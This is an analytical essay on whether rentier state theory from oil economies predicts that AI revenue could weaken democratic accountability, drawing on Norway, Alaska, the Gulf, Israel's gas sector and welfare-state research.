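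The Gulf states have provided something like the opposite test by taking benefits away. *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds*, a Rice University article, describes research by Jim Krane, an energy specialist there. Scholars had treated cheap fuel and electricity as a right that Gulf rulers could not withdraw. From 2014, at least nine governments in the Middle East and North Africa cut energy subsidies, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax. Krane found that citizens were "largely accepting their losses without making demands for democracy".

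This counts against the fiscal contract, under which new taxes should bring new demands for representation. It does not count against Drago and Laine's fear, and may support it, since rulers took something away and gave no political rights in return. Krane himself mentions heightened repression and notes that oil rents still pay for many public salaries. A 5 per cent tax is also a mild test in a state that still depends on oil.

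Institutions seem to matter for taxation too. *Is there a fiscal resource curse?* (Masi, Savoia and Sen, 2024) covers 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015. Rents from resources concentrated in a small area, such as oil, were associated with a weaker capacity to raise taxes, while rents from resources spread over a wide area were not. This association disappeared where the constitution put effective limits on the executive. Masi and colleagues think this is because a parliament that audits the budget can notice when the government is neglecting its tax system. AI income is concentrated in a few large companies, which makes it more like oil than farmland. But audits could not protect income tax revenue if people no longer had wages to tax.

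### Generosity or neglect?

The original rentier state theory did not predict that oil-rich rulers would neglect their people. The Gulf governments Beblawi described handed out land, money and jobs. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Eibl and Hertog, who describe two contrasting views among researchers. Writers in the rentier tradition expect rulers to pacify the population with generous welfare. Formal models of oil-rich autocracies predict that a small elite will keep the money, because it does not need a productive population to get rich.

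Oman fits the first prediction and Equatorial Guinea the second, although both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when their long-serving autocrats took power. Because the theory is consistent with both outcomes, it is not enough on its own to predict which one the citizens of an AI-funded state would experience. Brock Smith found that education and infant survival improved after resource discoveries, which suggests that neglect is not the usual result.

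Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, and expect oil-rich elites to spend little on welfare where that threat is weak. Drago and Laine accept this but do not find it reassuring. They argue that a ruler who buys off the public still has no economic reason to invest in people and can return to repression later.

Oman's public services improved for about four decades, so concessions can last a long time. AI might also make medicine and teaching much cheaper, which would lower the cost of keeping the public content. Even a ruler with little to fear might pay that cost as insurance. Applying rentier state theory to AI therefore supports the prediction that governments will lose one reason to look after people. It supports a prediction of neglect only if rulers also have nothing to fear from the public, at the polls or in the streets. That depends on how AI affects elections,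 armies and police, which can't be inferred from the history of oil revenue.

### Can resources damage good institutions?

One reader of Drago and Laine's essays objected online that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions prevented a resource curse. Drago replied with passages from Karl's 1997 book on oil states, which argues that economies and institutions continually shape each other. In her account, a country's leading export determines how the state raises money, which determines what kind of state it becomes. If she is right, researchers should not treat institutions as a fixed protection against the curse, because the export revenue can change them.

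There is some evidence for this. Masi and Ricciuti describe a study of São Tomé, an island state off West Africa, where perceived corruption rose by almost 10 per cent after an oil announcement, relative to Cape Verde, a similar country without oil. Another study they cite found that extra government revenue made Brazilian municipalities more corrupt and their mayors harder to remove. Smith and Waldner summarise research finding that African countries that depended on resources were more likely to slide back from democracy between 1994 and 1998. Mehlum and colleagues acknowledge that politicians may wreck institutions to get at the rent, but note that the correlation between resources and institutional quality is weak across countries.

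Karl's argument gives Drago limited support. The passage Drago quoted exempts countries that had done significant state building before the export industry arrived, which is very close to the objection he was answering. Her work on Venezuela also credits oil with sustaining a democracy.

Drago's other main example, from the sociologist Miguel Centeno, is more worrying for a country that already has a working tax system. In the nineteenth century Peru earned so much from guano, seabird droppings exported as fertiliser, that it abolished other taxes, borrowed heavily and put off modernising its finances. Peru chose to give up those taxes, whereas an AI-funded state might lose its income tax without choosing to. Either way, a government that stops collecting a tax has little reason to keep the inspectors and records it would need to start collecting it again.

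## Would established democracies hold?

Most of the classic rentier states had no elected government when the oil money arrived, whereas many of the countries that could earn large AI incomes already have one. The United States and its main allies hold competitive elections, have courts that can overrule ministers, and run pensions, schools and health programmes that voters will defend. Critics of the analogy infer that these countries could gain a large new source of revenue and stay accountable. A reader of Drago's first essay made part of this objection specifically about AI in the online discussion. Drago and Laine concede some of it, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse.

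### Taking benefits away

The reader pointed out that many failed rentier states were poor or badly organised before they found their resource, so their governments could keep people poor by doing nothing. A government in a rich democracy would have to take away income that people already have and close schools that children already attend, which the reader expected to cause mass unrest. If AI produced enormous rents, its owners might also prefer to pay for modest welfare and keep the peace.

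Research on welfare states gives this some support. The political scientist Paul Pierson found in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that most social programmes survived Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher largely intact, although both leaders wanted to cut social spending. People who receive a benefit know what they would lose and organise to keep it, while the taxpayers who would gain from a cut barely notice. In 2017 Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress and still failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which had extended health insurance to millions of Americans.

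New or temporary benefits are easier to withdraw. In 2021 Congress expanded the child tax credit for one year. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent that year and rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022, after the expansion had lapsed. Other pandemic aid ended too, so the credit does not explain the whole rise. Still, voters did not force Congress to restore the expansion. A basic income for people who lost their jobs to AI would also start as a new benefit, and a government could let it fall behind prices without voting to abolish it.

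The largest loss in Drago and Laine's scenario would be wages, which employers would stop paying without any legislature having to repeal anything. Voters' attachment to existing programmes might save their schools and pensions, but wages are not a government benefit, so voters would have to win a replacement for them from scratch.

### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, attribute its success largely to conditions already in place when it began producing oil in the early 1970s. It had a long democratic tradition and an efficient civil service. Many regions and classes had a voice in politics and could block any group that tried to grab the money. Earlier industries, built partly on hydroelectric power, had also produced a strong labour movement, which wanted the wealth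 to benefit the wider population.

The Norwegian state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and owns large stakes in the fields. It puts its net oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. Under a rule from 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they first set at 4 per cent and now set at 3. Drago and Laine put the fund at more than $1.7 trillion. Three per cent of that is $51 billion a year, or roughly $9,000 for each Norwegian.

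Norwegians still pay for most of their government. In recent budgets, withdrawals from Norway's oil fund have covered between a fifth and a quarter of spending, and taxes on the non-oil economy have covered most of the remainder. Norway therefore depends on oil less than oil's 30 per cent share of state revenue suggests, and its fiscal contract remains largely in place.

Mehlum and colleagues also explain why Norwegian voters chose public services over tax cuts. Most people earn less than the average income, because a few very high incomes raise the average. They gain more from a hospital than from a tax cut, which mainly helps the rich. Norway has expensive petrol and good public health care, while many less democratic oil exporters offer cheap petrol to influential groups and neglect health care. This reasoning would apply even more strongly to an AI-funded democracy, provided that votes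 still decided policy. If a few shareholders owned most of the wealth, nearly everybody else would be below the average, and an overwhelming majority would favour sharing the money.

But Norway never stopped needing its workers. The share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65 per cent in 1970 to 80 per cent in 2006, mainly because more women took jobs. Public spending on education and childcare helped them do so, and growing public services employed many of them. In return for its spending on people, the state got workers and tax revenue. In Drago and Laine's scenario that return disappears, and so does the labour movement's power to stop production. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a very large rent while its people still work, which is a weaker conclusion than the critics need.

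Drago and Laine reply that few countries can copy Norway. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who noted that Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, a sound legal system and an attentive press. They add that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row, and that countries rarely build excellent institutions in anticipation of finding oil. This is a good reason not to offer Norway as a model to a poor autocracy, but a weaker answer to critics who are talking about established democracies, which already have much of what Holden lists. The United States may still find Norway's fund hard to copy, because a government with large deficits will be tempted to spend new revenue at once.

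### Oil and gas money in other democracies

American states are easier to compare with one another than Norway and the Congo are, because they share a constitution, a currency and federal courts. *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008), by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe, used 73 years of data on the states and case studies of Texas and Louisiana. It found that states that depended more on natural resources grew more slowly, developed less well and had less competitive politics.

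Louisiana's history suggests how this can happen. Huey Long, who became governor in 1928, used taxes on oil and other resources to give schoolchildren free textbooks, and built a political machine that dominated the state. But Texas and Louisiana also belonged to the one-party South, where Democrats had shut most Black citizens out of voting, so oil's influence is hard to separate from that history. The harm Goldberg and his colleagues found was to competition within a democracy, and elections continued. Smith and Waldner likewise note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped make them major economic powers.

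The revenue side of rentier state theory seems to hold in American states. James found in *Governments of resource-rich states lower income taxes and restrict public expenditure* that state governments lower tax rates when resource prices rise and cut spending when prices fall. Wyoming, Alaska and Texas have no personal income tax.

Alaska also pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, which is probably the nearest thing to a basic income from AI revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. Alaskans could punish a politician for the cut without getting all the money back. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore the dividend in full, but for years afterwards the legislature paid less than the old formula required.

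Other researchers find that the effects depend on a state's politics. Tyburski, Egan and Schneider (2019), in *Deep Determinants of Corruption?*, used federal corruption convictions from 1976 to 2012 to argue that resource extraction makes corruption worse only in states that were already corrupt. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found that oil royalties help Brazilian mayors win re-election where institutions are weak. Resource money also makes office more valuable, which gives candidates more reason to attack their opponents. Lehrer and Raveh (2024) analysed more than five million television advertisements from elections for governor and estimated that a large windfall (one standard deviation) increases negative campaigning by about 10 per cent.

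Israel, which discovered large offshore gas fields in 2009 and 2010, is a more worrying case. Paz-Sawicki (2026), in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?*, describes a study with Lior Herman based on 22 interviews with senior officials, regulators and industry figures, along with public records and the press. At first the public did well. In 2011 Israel doubled the public's share of the profits, despite heavy lobbying of the finance minister, Yuval Steinitz, including by the Obama administration on behalf of an American gas company. It later limited exports too. Then in 2015 the competition commissioner, David Gilo, tried to break up the gas monopoly, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened, and the government adopted a plan that left 90 per cent of the gas with the monopoly and kept prices high.

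Herman and Paz-Sawicki propose that the industry weakened the institutions that should have controlled it. They identified 32 former public officials who moved into the gas industry, including three competition commissioners and three oil and gas commissioners. Gas owners had stakes in, or business ties with, the two leading television channels and several newspaper groups, and the industry used its advertising to reward supportive outlets and punish others. Several regulators who opposed the 2015 plan lost their posts. One interviewee called the episode a "small crack" that later spread through the civil service, as politicians overrode professional advice more often.

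Herman and Paz-Sawicki suggest that gas may have worsened existing trends in Israel's democratic decline, but they do not claim that it caused the decline. The V-Dem Institute, which rates democracies, downgraded Israel in 2023, but the occupation of the Palestinian population, rising ultra-nationalism and powerful religious institutions had also strained its democracy. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) conclude that oil did not drive the recent democratic backsliding in Guyana, a democracy that recently found oil. They largely blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country.

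The Israeli government never came to depend on gas revenue, so any damage gas did came through lobbying rather than a change in who paid for the state. Lobbying by AI companies could do similar damage long before any AI-funded state existed, since it takes only a few rich companies and some inexperienced regulators. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's demand for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies more interest in capturing their regulators. However, established democracies have long lived with similar lobbying from banks and drug companies.

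### Workers, soldiers and officials

Proponents can accept all this evidence and still expect AI to do more damage than oil, because AI could also replace the workers, soldiers and officials whom every democracy with oil or gas has needed. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) uses East Germany to show how much labour AI could save in surveillance alone. In the country's last years, its secret police employed about 90,000 people and used roughly 190,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million.

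For an established democracy, proponents also have to explain why elections would stop protecting people. Drago and Laine argue that citizens can remove their leaders because the leaders cannot have an economy or an army without them. An online essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, extends this argument to courts, parties and civic groups, whose power also depends on what citizens can refuse to do. If a president loses an election and will not leave, a court can order the president out, but the order works only if police and soldiers obey it. If machines replaced them, the outcome would depend on who controlled the machines.

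In August 2026 the legal scholar Stephen Holmes, in *The AI curse*, made a similar argument from the history of rights. He grants that "data centers are not oil wells", but thinks the politics are alike whenever wealth needs little continuing contribution from the population. Workers, women, soldiers and dissidents won their rights by making it dangerous to exclude them, and the rights lasted partly because the powerful needed these people. States that fought with mass armies needed recruits and therefore some consent. Industrial cities paid for sewers in poor districts because disease spread to rich ones. In Holmes's view, AI can weaken this bargain by making elites less dependent on people, even if people are still useful. People who lived on a stipend would have nothing to withhold, even though they could still buy things.

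Holmes counts votes among the things citizens can withhold, along with labour, taxes and sons. But a politician who can lose office needs votes even from people who produce nothing. Most pensioners do not work, yet many rich democracies protect them better than other groups. Proponents could answer that workers defend pensions because they expect to draw one. The end of conscription is another partial test. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and Americans did not lose political rights as a result, although their government still needed their work and taxes. No one has observed a democracy that stopped needing its citizens' work, taxes and military service all at once.

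Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia, but argue that incentives shape them in the long run. They cite research on early metalworking. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Iron later armed whole armies, and power spread out again. But these changes took centuries, and the example doesn't show whether a democracy would last ten years or two hundred after it stopped needing its citizens.

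In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) doubts that rulers can escape dependence on people, at least for the foreseeable future. He argues that an autocrat who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it, and cannot judge their work. When IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered tech workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription. This dependence limits what a ruler can do, but it does little to protect everybody else. Russia treated its engineers well because it needed them, as Holmes's argument would predict, and it went on conscripting other people.

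The more proponents rely on this reply, the less they can use oil states as evidence. Oil states have all still needed workers, soldiers and officials, so their record shows only what happens when a government needs its people less as taxpayers. In established democracies, the harm from that has been modest. To predict something much worse, proponents must also claim that accountability rests on the state's need for its people and that AI will end this need. The evidence for the first claim comes from the history of armies, strikes and voting rights, and the second is a forecast about technology. Smith and Waldner argue that there is hardly any political resource curse, but whether they are right does not settle either claim.

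### Can voters act first?

Critics can answer that voters have time to protect themselves before they lose their leverage, because governments still need their people. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024, and 46 per cent in Britain. Some workers have already won protections. American dockworkers went on strike and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they wanted. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. But both groups won by stopping work, the form of leverage that AI threatens most directly.

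Holmes sees another source of leverage in data centres, which need land, water, electricity and local permission. He cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, and 48 per cent strongly opposed it. But people have this leverage only while companies need their permission. Holmes warns that a government committed to the industry could force landowners to sell, override local planning decisions by federal law, or use emergency powers over the electricity grid.

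Companies can also go elsewhere. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the 2026 elections to push developers towards less suitable sites and longer waits for electricity, with some states losing investment to others. A county that refuses a data centre may protect its residents while slightly raising the cost of AI for everyone, but it gains no say over how the industry's profits are shared.

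American voters had a wider say in the midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) described AI as an issue in both parties' campaigns, which raised job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news outlet Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The industry evidently did not get the result it wanted despite its spending, but most voters in this election still lived on wages or on pensions they had earned.

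Delay could make action harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI, restraining it will cause more immediate harm. Voters may also come to support further development for its medical or scientific benefits, although job losses could turn them against it. Drago and Laine similarly fear that the curse could take hold while reformers are still strengthening institutions. People may want protection most after they have lost their jobs, when they can no longer strike for it. Laws that commit future revenue are easier to pass before anyone relies on the money. Norway's parliament created its oil fund in 1990, six years before the government made its first deposit.
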